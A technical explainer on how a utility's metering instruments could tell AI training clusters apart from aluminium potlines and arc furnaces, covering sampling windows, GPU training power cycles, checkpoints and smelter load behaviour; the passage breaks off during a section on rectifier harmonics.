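# Telling AI training from smelter and arc-furnace demand in a utility's metering

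## What a utility measures at a large customer's connection

Training a large AI model, smelting aluminium and melting scrap steel in an arc furnace are among the largest single-site uses of electricity. Each can draw hundreds of megawatts, about as much as a small city, through a few high-voltage lines. The host utility, which delivers the power, measures the flow at the connection point, where the site's equipment meets the utility's network. If a training cluster (thousands of AI chips working on one model) took over a former smelter or steel mill and drew its power through the old lines, would the utility's instruments show the difference?

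Utilities may need to tell AI training from metal production because developers are short of places to connect to the grid, and closed metal plants already have the lines and substations. The two uses can differ in how their power demand varies over time. The amount of power does not distinguish them, since both may run close to the connection's limit. Grid engineers need to know how demand varies to plan, and so would anyone who wanted to confirm from outside a site whether it was training AI models.

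One such site is in Hawesville, Kentucky. TeraWulf (2026), a data-centre company, told state officials in its energy plan that it is building a 482 MW data centre where Century Aluminum ran a smelter until 2022, and that the AI developer Anthropic has leased it for 20 years. The host utility is a cooperative, Big Rivers Electric Corporation. Its *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) identifies the lines as the ones that once served the smelter. The wholesale market still labels the connection "BREC.Century", after the old owner. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) approved the service agreement on 21 August 2026.

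Other smelters are also giving way to data centres. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), retold Bloomberg's reporting on Alcoa's Massena East plant in New York State, which closed in 2014. The site's existing equipment can deliver up to 435 MW, and a bitcoin-mining firm there wants to turn the whole site into a data centre of up to 635 MW. By the article's estimate, smelters lose out because a new one in the United States needs power at around $40 per megawatt-hour for decades to compete, while a data centre can still operate normally at around $115.

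The newcomers behave differently from the loads that utilities are used to. ESIG's *Historical and Modern Large Loads*, a white paper from an association of grid specialists, points out that data centres connect through power electronics and can change their consumption at unprecedented speed. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) finds the present rules inadequate for such loads, because they date from a time when most large customers operated differently. (NERC is the body that writes the mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid.)

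The service agreement for the Hawesville data centre, which TeraWulf attached to its plan, lets utility staff enter the substation and reach the metering equipment, but not enter the data centre itself. The customer must send an hourly load forecast for each day, and the utilities can ask for further information. Everything else they learn comes from instruments that measure the total load on five 161 kV circuits. TeraWulf puts the site's computing capacity at about 370 MW, which leaves well over 100 MW of the contracted supply for cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity. The meters record cooling and losses together with the chips' consumption.

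### Power, energy and what an average hides

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured at this scale in megawatts (MW, or millions of watts). Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh).

An invented example site helps to keep the two apart. It draws 100 MW for the first 0.7 of every second and 70 MW for the remaining 0.3, a simplified version of the training cycle, in which the chips of a large run alternate roughly once a second between computing and exchanging results. Over an hour the site uses

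0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91 MWh,

so its average power is 91 MW. A machine that drew a steady 91 MW would use exactly the same energy. An instrument that reports only the hourly total cannot separate the two, however accurate it is.

The stretch of time over which an instrument averages is its window. How much of a variation survives depends on the window's length compared with the variation's own period. For a smooth, wave-like variation that repeats *f* times a second, a window of *T* seconds multiplies the size of the swing by

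|sin(π*fT*) / (π*fT*)|.

An averaging window one fifth as long as the cycle preserves about 94% of the swing, and one half as long preserves 64%. A window exactly one cycle long preserves none of it, because the highs and lows cancel. Some of the swing remains in longer windows that don't span a whole number of cycles, but this remainder shrinks as the window grows.

Utilities often summarise a customer by its load factor, which is average power divided by the highest demand in the same period. A load factor near 1 means steady use. For billing, however, the highest demand is normally the highest average over one metering interval, so brief peaks within an interval do not count. If the example site ran for a month without a break, its load factor would be 1 on half-hourly readings, even though its average power is only 91% of its true peak.

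### Alternating current and reactive power

On an alternating-current grid, the voltage and current oscillate at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and at 50 Hz in Europe. Slower changes in how much power a site draws are also measured in hertz. The example site takes 60 Hz electricity, and its consumption rises and falls at 1 Hz. "Mains cycle" here means one cycle of the voltage or current, which lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz.

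When the current rises and falls in step with the voltage, all the power does work, as heat, motion or computation. Engineers call this active power. Motors, transformers and many converters pull the current out of step. Part of the power then flows into magnetic or electric fields and back out again within each mains cycle, doing no net work. This is reactive power, in megavars (Mvar). It matters to the host utility because it takes up room on the lines and shifts the local voltage. For clean waves, active power *P*, reactive power *Q* and the total the lines must carry, *S*, obey

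*S*² = *P*² + *Q*²,

and the ratio *P*/*S* is the power factor. The Hawesville agreement asks for a power factor of at least 95% in normal operation. At that limit a site drawing 100 MW would also exchange about 33 Mvar with the grid.

Connection agreements also refer to harmonics, which are distortions of the wave at multiples of the mains frequency, and imbalance, which is a difference in current between the three conductors that carry the supply. At Hawesville, harmonic current above the limits in the industry standard IEEE 519 or an imbalance of more than 5% counts as a "system disturbance". TeraWulf's agreement gives Big Rivers the main responsibility for deciding whether a disturbance exists and who caused it, which it could not do using a meter that only adds up energy.

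### Why the number of readings matters

Some instruments average over a window and others take snapshots, but both produce separate readings, and the spacing between readings limits what the record can show. Power Monitors' *sampling rate in pq recorders*, a note from an instrument maker, gives the usual rule, the Nyquist theorem: the highest frequency present in sampled data is half the sampling frequency. An instrument therefore has to take more than two readings a second to follow a 1 Hz variation.

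Too few snapshots can hide a real pattern or create a false one, which engineers call an alias. A device that read the example site's power exactly once a second would catch the same point in the cycle every time and show a flat line, at 100 MW or 70 MW depending on when it started. If it read every 1.1 seconds, each reading would land a tenth of a cycle later than the one before, and the record would show a false, slow swing with a period of 11 seconds. Averaging over a suitable window before storing each reading suppresses aliases, but it also suppresses the real variation.

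Two readings per cycle are the minimum needed to show that a pattern repeats at a given rate. Recovering its shape, such as the abrupt step between 100 and 70 MW, takes many more, because a sharp edge contains much higher frequencies than the rate at which it recurs.

### The instruments, from slow to fast

**Interval meters** are the only instrument that every large customer can expect, because the bill depends on them. They record the energy used in each fixed period, commonly 5 to 60 minutes. At Hawesville, Big Rivers installs, owns and maintains the meters, which are read about once a month, and the contract defines peak demand as the highest 30-minute average. The wholesale energy charge also depends on the gap between the customer's hourly forecast and its actual use, so the utility needs hourly readings as well as the total.

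The bill can be much less informative than the meter readings behind it. Under the Hawesville terms, billing demand is the greater of the highest 30-minute reading and the maximum contract demand of 482 MW. Unless the site exceeds its contract, the monthly demand figure will therefore be 482 MW whether the halls are full or empty. To learn how the site behaves, one would need the stored interval readings.

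**Control-room telemetry** helps operators run the grid from minute to minute. Substation equipment sends active and reactive power, voltage, current and switch positions to a control centre every few seconds. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compares the requirements of seven North American utilities and grid operators. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, asks for readings from large loads at least every 10 seconds, and the Midwestern utility Ameren asks for continuous telemetry of power, current and voltage. Control centres usually archive these readings, but many archives save a new value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, so they can lose a small, regular variation that the original readings captured.

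**Power-quality monitors** check whether the supply stays within agreed limits, and whether one customer is spoiling it for others. They sample voltage and current many times in each mains cycle and reduce the samples to averages and indices. An international standard, IEC 61000-4-30, fixes how they do this, so that two instruments on the same line give the same answer. The instrument maker Fluke sets out the windows for Class A, the standard's more accurate grade:

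- a basic value over 10 mains cycles at 50 Hz or 12 at 60 Hz, about 200 milliseconds in both cases
- a value over 150 or 180 cycles, about 3 seconds
- a 10-minute value
- a 2-hour value, which Fluke links to long-term flicker (repeated small voltage changes that make lamps visibly vary).

The two shorter windows are defined by a number of mains cycles, so their length varies slightly with the grid's frequency, while the longer ones are set by clock time. According to powerquality.blog's *Knowing IEC 61000-4-30 Class A* (2021), each 10-minute window begins at an absolute 10-minute mark, and the standard includes a step that resynchronises the cycle-counted values to fit it. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the current edition, *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)*, lists the same longer windows, along with methods for detecting dips, swells, interruptions and rapid changes of voltage.

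A utility keeps far fewer values than its monitor calculates. Recording one quantity every 200 milliseconds produces 432,000 values a day, compared with 144 at 10-minute resolution. The 10-minute values are enough for routine compliance checks. Schneider Electric's *Harmonic voltage* describes a check against the European supply standard EN 50160 that covers one week in 10-minute steps. The voltage passes if no more than 5% of the steps, or about 50 of 1,008, exceed the harmonic limits. Utilities tend to keep faster data only around events that cross a preset threshold.

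Some utilities, though, ask for a good deal of data. Zahedi and colleagues report that Dominion, which serves Virginia's data-centre cluster, has permanent monitors at the connection point that log active and reactive power, harmonics up to the 50th multiple, flicker, imbalance and frequency, with at least 90 days of storage. The active power log matters here because IEC 61000-4-30 is mainly concerned with voltage, and a monitor set up only to judge voltage might leave no direct record of how much power the site drew. Zahedi and colleagues call these logs "high-resolution", which could mean anything from fractions of a second to minutes.

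**Phasor measurement units** report the size and angle of the voltage and current waves, and the grid's frequency, tens of times a second. The angle shows how far a wave at one place is ahead of or behind a wave at another, so the units need a shared clock. Draft operating rules from ERCOT (2014) called for at least 30 readings a second, satellite timing accurate to within a microsecond (about 0.02 of a degree of a 60 Hz wave), and a link to a central data collection point. Many units on 60 Hz grids can report 60 times a second, once per mains cycle. Engineers use the data to reconstruct disturbances and to spot oscillations that spread across a region.

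ERCOT's draft accepted fault recorders, protective relays and meters in place of a separate phasor unit if they could do the same work. Gehringer, writing for the equipment supplier NovaTech, describes one commercial recorder that captures frequency, total active and reactive power, and the voltage and current of each phase 30 times a second. It keeps ten days of continuous data to satisfy the NERC standard PRC-002. That is short compared with Dominion's 90 days, so an investigator who wanted last month's data would need the utility to have archived it elsewhere.

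Few connections are certain to have a disturbance or fault recorder. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) leaves regional coordinators to decide which parts of the grid need continuous disturbance recording, and transmission owners to choose where to put fault recorders.

**Fault recorders** sample the fastest of the group and keep the least data. They store the voltage and current waveforms only when something triggers them, so they don't record ordinary operation. NERC's *PRC-002-2 Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements* (2014) required at least 16 samples per mains cycle, or 960 a second at 60 Hz. A standard record covers at least 30 cycles (half a second), including two from before the trigger. The required triggers are abnormally high current and abnormally low voltage. Engineers use these records to work out what happened in a short circuit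 and whether the protective equipment cleared it properly.

The limit in the third column below is two time steps. Under the sampling rule, a record can capture a repeating pattern only if each cycle lasts longer than that.

| Instrument | Time step | Limit for repeating patterns | Main quantities | What the utility usually keeps | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval meter | 5 to 60 min | 10 min to 2 h | Energy | Every interval | Billing |
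| Control-room telemetry | Seconds; 10 s or less at ERCOT | Up to 20 s | Active and reactive power, voltage, current, switch positions | Archived readings, often thinned | Running the grid |
| Power-quality monitor, basic values | About 0.2 s | About 0.4 s | Voltage, current, harmonics; power where the utility asks for it | Mostly short stretches around events | Input to the longer averages |
| Power-quality monitor, longer averages | About 3 s; 10 min | About 6 s; 20 min | The same, plus flicker | Mainly 10-minute values, for months | Checking supply limits |
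| Phasor measurement unit | 1/30 to 1/60 s | 1/15 to 1/30 s | Size and angle of voltage and current, frequency | Continuous stream; ten days under PRC-002 | Studying disturbances and oscillations |
| Fault recorder | About 1 ms | About 2 ms | Voltage and current waves | Half a second or more per trigger | Analysing faults |

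## How a training run draws power

Training a large AI model means repeating one short procedure, called an iteration, many thousands of times. Tens of thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), run each iteration together, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls with each one. Slower events, such as saving the model or recovering from a breakdown, cause larger and less regular changes in power.

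### One iteration

At the start of an iteration, each chip (or each group of chips that together hold one copy of the model) takes its own small batch of training data. It runs the batch through the model to make predictions in the forward pass. It then works out how each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contributed to the errors in those predictions. This second step is the backward pass, and it produces a long list of corrections called the gradient. Both passes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits busy and its power close to the rated maximum, which is 700 W for Nvidia's widely used H100 training chip.

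Each copy of the model has now processed different data and computed a different gradient. The chips have to combine these gradients and apply the same correction to every copy, or the copies would diverge. Sending numbers over a network takes far less power than multiplying them, and much of each chip is idle during the exchange. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a GPU's power in this phase can be close to its idle level. No chip can begin the next iteration until the exchange is complete, so they all slow down and speed up together.

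*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), from ESIG's task force on large loads, describes two smaller dips in power during the computing phase. One comes between the forward and backward passes, while the software measures the errors, and the other while it adjusts the model. These dips seem to matter much less than the wait for other chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a single Nvidia A100 at full load. It drew about 370 W, and the training cycle changed that by only a few watts, or about 0.4%. A chip working alone has no other chips to exchange gradients with, so it hardly pauses.

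### Why thousands of chips add up

Utilities are used to small loads averaging out. Thousands of households switch their kettles on at unrelated times, so a town's total demand changes much more smoothly than any one home's.

Suppose the power draw of each of *N* chips swings by *a* watts. If the swings are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined swing typically grows only as √*N* × *a*. If the chips move in step, the combined swing is *N* × *a*. For 100,000 chips that each swing by 600 W, the combined swing would be about 0.2 MW with independent timing and 60 MW with synchronised timing.

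Measurements support the second rule, at least at small scale. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) recorded the power of servers fine-tuning the language model Llama-2 70B (training it further, usually on a smaller dataset). The standard deviation of the power rose linearly with the number of servers. Kimpson and colleagues also found a ripple at 0.31–0.45 Hz on their A100, which they trace to the card's own power controls. They expect this ripple to grow more slowly, roughly as √*N*, because each card's controls run independently. It should therefore become less noticeable beside the training cycle in a large cluster.

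The power swing at the connection point is slightly larger than the sum of the chips' swings, because a site loses some electricity before it reaches them. In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) assume that an H100 falls from 700 W to about 100 W and that 90% of the power entering the site reaches the chips. Each chip then adds 667 W to the swing, and 100,000 chips add 66.7 MW. The paper presents this as an upper limit.

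### What the recordings show

Much of the later work relies on one recording, which Choukse and colleagues took from H100 racks during a large production job. Most of the variation is between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that worries grid engineers because generators and long transmission lines can oscillate at some of the same frequencies. Choukse and colleagues say that such swings can reach tens of megawatts within one data centre. Their published trace comes from racks, though, and the pattern at the connection point may differ. Meier and colleagues warn that rack profiles can change shape when many racks and halls are added together.

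Iterations longer than five seconds can still produce power swings at 0.2 to 3 Hz, because the cycle's sharp edges add harmonics at multiples of its own rate, not of the mains frequency. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) analysed a trace based on the same recording and found that the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. These dips gave a prominent peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the range that Choukse and colleagues emphasise.

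The length of the training cycle therefore varies, and "once a second" is only a convenient figure. Choukse and colleagues say that the swings can repeat at intervals from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Chaudhary and colleagues work with iterations of one to ten seconds. Developers can change the length, for example by processing more data between exchanges.

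*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) also cites work that found faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power phase. Server power supplies probably smooth out some of these before they leave the rack. According to Meier and colleagues, a GPU's demand can jump within microseconds, but the server's power supply spreads the change over up to about 50 milliseconds. A 30 Hz fluctuation completes a cycle in 33 milliseconds, so the supply should weaken it considerably.

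### An 80% drop in a chip and a 30% drop in a site

Published figures for how far power drops during a training cycle vary widely. Jensen and colleagues give a nearly instant 80% drop for an H100, and estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses an average drop of 30% to study the effect of training on the grid.

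The figures differ partly because they cover different equipment. The 35 MW covers only the chips, 50,000 of them at 700 W each. A real site also powers processors, memory, network equipment, fans and cooling, and most of this equipment's power draw doesn't change with the chips' draw from second to second. Chaudhary and colleagues place changes in cooling load below 0.1 Hz, much too slow to follow a one-second cycle. Krajacic and colleagues put servers at 60–90% of a data centre's consumption, and Choukse and colleagues attribute more than half of a server's power budget to its GPUs.

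At a 100 MW site, the servers might use 80 MW and the GPUs 60% of that, or 48 MW. If the GPUs' power falls by 80% and everything else holds steady, the site's demand drops by about 38 MW. If the servers use only 60 MW and the GPUs half of that, the same 80% fall cuts demand by 24 MW. Ko and Zhu's figure lies between these two results.

The chips' power draw may also fall by less than 80%. Chaudhary and colleagues list three ways real jobs depart from their upper limit: power during communication stays above true idle, timing varies from one iteration to the next, and smoothing makes the changes in power less abrupt. Irregular timing weakens the rhythm but doesn't make any single dip shallower.

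It is also uncertain whether the 30% figure applies to a whole site. Ko and Zhu apply it to the training job's own power. Kimpson and colleagues reuse their numbers but add a fixed overhead for the rest of the facility, which reduces the drop to about 23% of the total. Meier and colleagues say that AI training sites run at a baseline of around 60–70% of peak, which leaves a swing of 30–40%. Krajacic and colleagues model a square wave between 50% and 100% of the computing load. A 30% drop at the connection point is a reasonable middle value, but an efficient site that uses little power for cooling could well exceed it.

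### Ko and Zhu's model of the cycle

Ko and Zhu turned the training cycle into a formula that can generate artificial power records. Each run has a basic rate *f*₀, and iteration *i* lasts

*Tᵢ* = 1 / [*f*₀(1 + *ξᵢ*)],

where *ξᵢ* is a small random number drawn afresh each time. During the first part of the iteration the power is *P*(1 + *u* + *n*), and during the rest it is *P*(1 − *d* + *n*). Here *P* is the job's nominal computing power, *u* is a small random shift for that iteration, *d* is the drop and *n* is rapid noise. The authors use the same structure for fine-tuning, with different values.

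| Quantity | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate, fixed for each run | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Random variation in rate between iterations (standard deviation) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of the iteration at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low-power phase | 30% | 80% |
| Random shift in the level of each phase (standard deviation) | 5% | 3% |
| Rapid noise at high power (standard deviation) | 2–5% | 1–3% |
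| Rapid noise at low power (standard deviation) | 1–3% | 0.5–2% |

Ko and Zhu based the values in their model on studies of GPUs, public power data from supercomputers, and grid reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They could not fit the model to measurements of a whole modern site because operators had not published any. The model is therefore best read as an informed assumption about what a utility would see.

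A model in which iteration lengths vary independently makes training look more regular than it is, because the average iteration rate never changes. Kimpson and colleagues point out that real disturbances last. The whole job runs at the speed of its slowest chip, and an overheated GPU or a congested network link can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes shift throughput by another 1–2% over a day. Their model therefore lets the average iteration rate drift slowly up and down.

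### Software and scheduling change the pattern

Developers dislike the low-power phase because expensive chips are standing idle. One remedy is to overlap communication with computing, so that a chip sends the first part of its gradient while still calculating the rest. This makes the dip shorter and shallower but rarely removes it, because, according to Choukse and colleagues, most jobs of this type still have a significant synchronisation step at the end of each iteration.

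Pipeline scheduling spreads out the idle time. The developer divides the model's layers between groups of chips, and small batches of data pass from one group to the next as on an assembly line. The last group is idle at the start of an iteration and other groups are idle at different moments, so the site's total power draw changes in several smaller steps instead of one large one. Jensen and colleagues note that schedulers that fill these idle periods can reduce some of the swings, although the result depends on the structure of the job and the schedulers do not help with sudden failures.

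Other designs lengthen the low phase. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of data passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, which often sit on different chips and have to exchange data constantly. Chaudhary and colleagues say that such jobs can spend more than half of each iteration communicating. Developers could also let chips update the model without waiting for one another, which would remove the common rhythm. Choukse and colleagues report that these asynchronous methods reduce accuracy and make training converge less reliably.

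A site may run several jobs at once, each cycling at its own rate. If two 50 MW jobs both drop by 30% for the last 0.3 seconds of a one-second cycle, the total falls from 100 to 70 MW once a second when they are in step. When they are half a cycle apart, the total falls to 85 MW twice a second. If one job runs at 1.00 Hz and the other at 1.05 Hz, the site shifts from the first pattern to the second and back every 20 seconds.

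With many equal jobs, the power swings would average out much as those of independent chips do. They average out little when one job takes up most of a data centre, as the largest runs can. Kimpson and colleagues, following Ko and Zhu, assign 90% of the computing power to one run and divide the rest among eight smaller ones.

### Checkpoints, starts and failures

During a long run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume after a failure. If the chips stop computing during the save, the site's power drops and stays down until the save is complete. The report calls this a checkpoint dip.

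A site's power demand probably dips when a training run saves a checkpoint. The storage equipment may well work harder during the save, but the chips use much more power, and Choukse and colleagues, who work with production clusters, say that the chips' computing resources sit idle or underused at that time. A field recording in a July 2025 NERC white paper also shows demand ramping down and up as a site moves between training and saving. However, *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers*, a 2025 review article by Chen, Wang and colleagues, lists checkpointing among the tasks that cause brief spikes in consumption.

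*Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* says that switching between training and saving a checkpoint can take less than a second. The white paper is attached to Eubanks (2025), *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, a filing by the staff of Missouri's utility regulator. Jensen and colleagues say that checkpoints, restarts and faults together cause large drops in power "every few minutes".

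The length of the dip depends on how much data the run saves and how fast the storage can write it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the run saves 14 bytes for each, including the working values it needs to resume. Writing those 14 terabytes at 500 gigabytes a second would take 28 seconds.

Asynchronous checkpointing removes most of this wait. The chips pause only to copy their data into their servers' ordinary memory, then resume training while the servers write the copy to storage. If 1,000 chips hold one complete copy of the model between them, each must copy 14 gigabytes. At 25 gigabytes a second, the pause lasts about half a second, hardly longer than a normal communication phase. The speeds in both calculations are assumptions. A site that saves its work this way might show no distinct checkpoint dips.

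The NERC white paper also contains a rare recording of a job starting, which a company called EdgeTunePower made with a high-speed recorder on a 50 MW block of a 200 MW training site. In the steepest part of the rise, demand increased at 1.9 times the rated level per second for about 250 milliseconds. If the rating is that of the block, demand rose by nearly half the block's capacity, or about 24 MW, in that time. Irregular spikes followed for as long as the recording showed active training. The white paper adds that AI training sites commonly rely on checkpoints instead of battery-backed supplies for their computing equipment, so there may be little between the chips and the grid to soften a sudden change.

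Breakdowns change the load just as abruptly. Training needs all of its machines, so one failure stops the whole job. Meier and colleagues say that this can remove 30–50% of the active load almost at once, after which the software reorganises the job and restarts it. The sequence can occur tens of times a day. A run may also span several data centres. If a fault disconnects one, the others pause too, and their utilities see a drop in load with no local cause.

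### Inference has no common rhythm

Inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests, runs on similar chips and can use just as much power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs switching rapidly between three states: processing the user's prompt, which draws the most power; generating the answer, which draws less; and idling. The site's demand depends on how much these changes coincide across its machines.

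Independent servers that handle user requests usually don't fluctuate in power together. Requests arrive at unpredictable times, and Kimpson and colleagues explain that serving software adds requests to a batch and removes them at every step, so each server's rhythm keeps changing. The servers' combined fluctuations therefore grow only as the square root of their number. Kimpson and colleagues base this account on how serving software works and have not checked it against measured power records.

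Descriptions of inference in the grid literature appear to conflict. Meier and colleagues mention power drops of 80–90% in under a second, while the NERC white paper says that inference does not show the rapid ramps of training. Both could easily be true, the first of a few servers and the second of a large site. Over longer periods, power demand from inference often follows user activity. Chen and colleagues describe a strong daily pattern, with peaks during working or social hours, whereas a training run continues day and night for weeks. Offline inference may be an exception, because a site that processes a large batch of stored requests on many synchronised servers could develop a power cycle much like that of training.

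### The example site

The invented example site draws 100 MW while computing and 70 MW the rest of the time, for an average of 91 MW. This cycle is close to the one in Ko and Zhu's model. The site spends 70% of its time computing, which is within their range, and its power drops by 30%, which matches their figure but is applied here to the whole site.

From time to time the example site also saves a checkpoint without the asynchronous method, and its power then stays at 40 MW for 30 seconds. This is lower than in the communication phase because the chips and much of the equipment around them have nothing to do. Each checkpoint reduces the site's energy use by

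(91 − 40) MW × 30 s = 1,530 MW-seconds, or 0.425 MWh.

To see how the fast cycle will appear in an instrument, it helps to split it into smooth waves. Krajacic and colleagues give the standard formula for a square wave. The component at *h* times the basic rate has an amplitude of

*A* = (4*F* / *h*π) × |sin(*h*π*D*)|,

where *F* is half the swing (15 MW here) and *D* is the share of time at high power (0.7). The amplitude, measured from the middle of the wave to its peak, is about 15.5 MW at 1 Hz, 9.1 MW at 2 Hz and 2.0 MW at 3 Hz. The example site has no random timing, drift or noise, so all of its variation falls exactly on these frequencies and their higher multiples. A real run would spread the same variation over a band around each of them.

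## How aluminium potlines and arc furnaces draw power

Potlines are among the steadiest industrial loads, and arc furnaces are among the most erratic. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025), a classification from Idaho National Laboratory, puts smelters and steel mills in the same size band, from 100 to 999 MW.

### A potline is one long circuit

Smelters make aluminium by passing direct current through alumina (aluminium oxide) dissolved in molten cryolite, a fluoride salt, at about 960 °C. The current separates the aluminium from the oxygen. Liquid metal collects at the bottom of the cell, or pot, while the oxygen slowly burns away the carbon anodes hanging in the bath. A cell needs only about 4 V but a very large current, over 400 kA in the newest designs (Wong, Larkin and colleagues, 2025, *Optimisation of Power Modulation for Hall-Héroult Cells*).

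Supplying each cell separately at 4 V would be impractical, so smelters connect the cells in series. The same current flows through every cell in turn, and the voltages add up. A line of 150 cells at 4.2 V each needs 630 V. At 160 kA it draws

630 V × 160 kA ≈ 101 MW,

which is close to the full power of the example site.

The amount of metal a cell makes depends on the current, so operators want the current to stay constant. Rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, keep it steady. In *Advanced power supply equipment for new aluminium smelter potline*, Cosandey and Knall, of the equipment maker ABB, explain that the rectifiers at an Icelandic smelter must hold the current practically constant even as the line's resistance and the grid's voltage change. With the current fixed, the line's power depends only on its total voltage, and no single cell contributes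 much to that. If the voltage across one of the 150 cells rises by one volt, the line draws an extra 0.16 MW.

The best public measurements come from Alcoa's Warrick smelter in Indiana. *Providing Reliability Services through Demand Response* (Todd, Caufield and colleagues, 2009) gives a load factor of at least 95% for smelting in general and at least 98% for Warrick. It puts the normal variation at about 1% of the total load. It equates this with 20–25% of the 10 to 15 MW by which the smelter adjusted its load in tests, or roughly 2 to 4 MW. Warrick's smelting load is about 500 MW, so 2 to 4 MW is less than 1% of it, and the paper's 1% figure is probably rounded up.

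Warrick's meters reported every two seconds, too slowly to capture variation at the speed of a training cycle. Potline power does vary that fast, because gas bubbles collect under the anodes and escape roughly once or twice a second, making each cell's voltage fluctuate by perhaps 20 mV. The cells bubble independently, so the fluctuations of 150 cells add up to only √150 × 20 mV, or about 0.25 V, which is 40 kW at 160 kA. The example site's 30 MW swing is about 750 times larger.

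### Why the current cannot stay off for long

The bath is so corrosive that it would eat through the cell's walls if it touched them. A layer of frozen cryolite, called the ledge, protects them. Operators therefore have to keep the bath liquid in the middle and frozen at the edge, which means matching the heat that the current produces to the heat that the cell loses. Wong and colleagues calculate the heat produced, in kilowatts, as

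*Q* = (*V* − *V*ₑₓₜ) × *I* − 6.6 *m*,

where *V* is the cell's voltage, *V*ₑₓₜ is the part of it lost in conductors outside the cell, *I* is the current in kiloamperes and *m* is the aluminium made, in kilograms per hour. The last term is the energy that goes into heating the raw materials and making the metal. A cell at 4.2 V and 160 kA that loses 0.2 V outside makes about 50 kg an hour, so it produces around 310 kW of heat. Nearly half of the electricity ends up as heat that has to escape.

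An aluminium cell keeps losing heat if the current stops. Düssel's *Paradigm Shift in the Indication of a Stable Cell during Power Modulation* gives figures for cells at the German company TRIMET that allow a rough estimate of the time available. A cell loses 325 kW in normal operation. Cooling its bath, liquid metal and the lower part of its anodes by 20 °C would release about 148 kWh, and freezing one tonne of bath would release another 144 kWh. Together these would cover the losses for about 54 minutes, by which time more than a fifth of a 4.5-tonne bath would be solid. The real time is somewhat longer because the losses shrink as the cell cools.

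This estimate fits what operators report. Todd and colleagues say that a single potline can stay off for minutes to about two hours, or three at most, depending on the state of the cells and the weather. A smelter with several potlines can reduce its load for longer by switching them off in turn.

The same stored heat lets cells tolerate fast changes in power, even a one-second cycle. Todd and colleagues explain that a cell's average power over a few hours is critical, while momentary variations hardly affect its temperature. A potline is therefore steady from second to second because its owner wants a constant current and has bought equipment that provides it, not because the cells need it.

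### What disturbs the flat line

Routine work on the cells goes on all day but barely changes a potline's power draw. Alcoa's *Warrick Fact Sheet* lists 150 cells per potline and 26 anodes per cell, with each anode lasting 20 days. Workers on each line therefore replace about 195 anodes a day, or one every seven minutes on average. They also remove the metal from each cell, which TRIMET does every 48 hours. Either job may shift a cell's voltage by a few tenths of a volt. On the 101 MW line, a 0.3 V shift changes the load by 48 kW, or 0.05%.

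An anode effect is more noticeable. When a cell runs short of alumina, a film of gas spreads under the anodes and blocks the current, and the cell's voltage jumps from about 4 V to typically 20–40 V. An extra 25 V adds 4 MW, or 4%, to the line's demand. The increase lasts until the control system has added alumina and broken up the film, usually within a few minutes. If the rectifiers have no voltage to spare, the current falls and the power rises by less. A well-run modern cell may go ten days or more between anode effects, but at one every ten days, a line of 150 cells would still have about 15 a day.

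Rectifier faults cause downward steps in a potline's load. A potline normally has several rectifier units in parallel, and smelters often install one more than they need so that the others can take over if one trips. Without a spare, losing one of five units could cut the current by up to a fifth until staff repair the failed unit.

The largest disturbance is the loss of a whole potline. Opening a circuit breaker removes the entire load within a few mains cycles. Smelters do this deliberately for some maintenance, and Todd and colleagues say that power normally returns within a few minutes. After a serious failure, the line may stay off for longer. AlCircle's *Alcoa Corporation shuts down one potline after power outage* reports that a temporary outage led Alcoa to shut one of Warrick's three potlines, which could produce about 50,000 tonnes a year. At a typical figure of around 15 MWh per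 tonne, that line would have drawn about 85 MW.

Shutdowns for economic reasons can last for years. TRIMET suspended 70% of the capacity at its three German smelters when energy prices soared in 2022. SMM's *Trimet's German Aluminum Smelters Restart Progressing Smoothly, Expected Full Capacity by End-2025* (2025) dates the announcement of the restart to April 2024. A smelter's load can therefore be flat from hour to hour and still change a lot over a year as cells return to service.

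### Rectifier harmonics

Rectifiers draw current in steps instead of a smooth wave, which creates harmonics. A design with *p* steps, or pulses, in each mains cycle ideally produces harmonics only at

*h* = *pn* ± 1, for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

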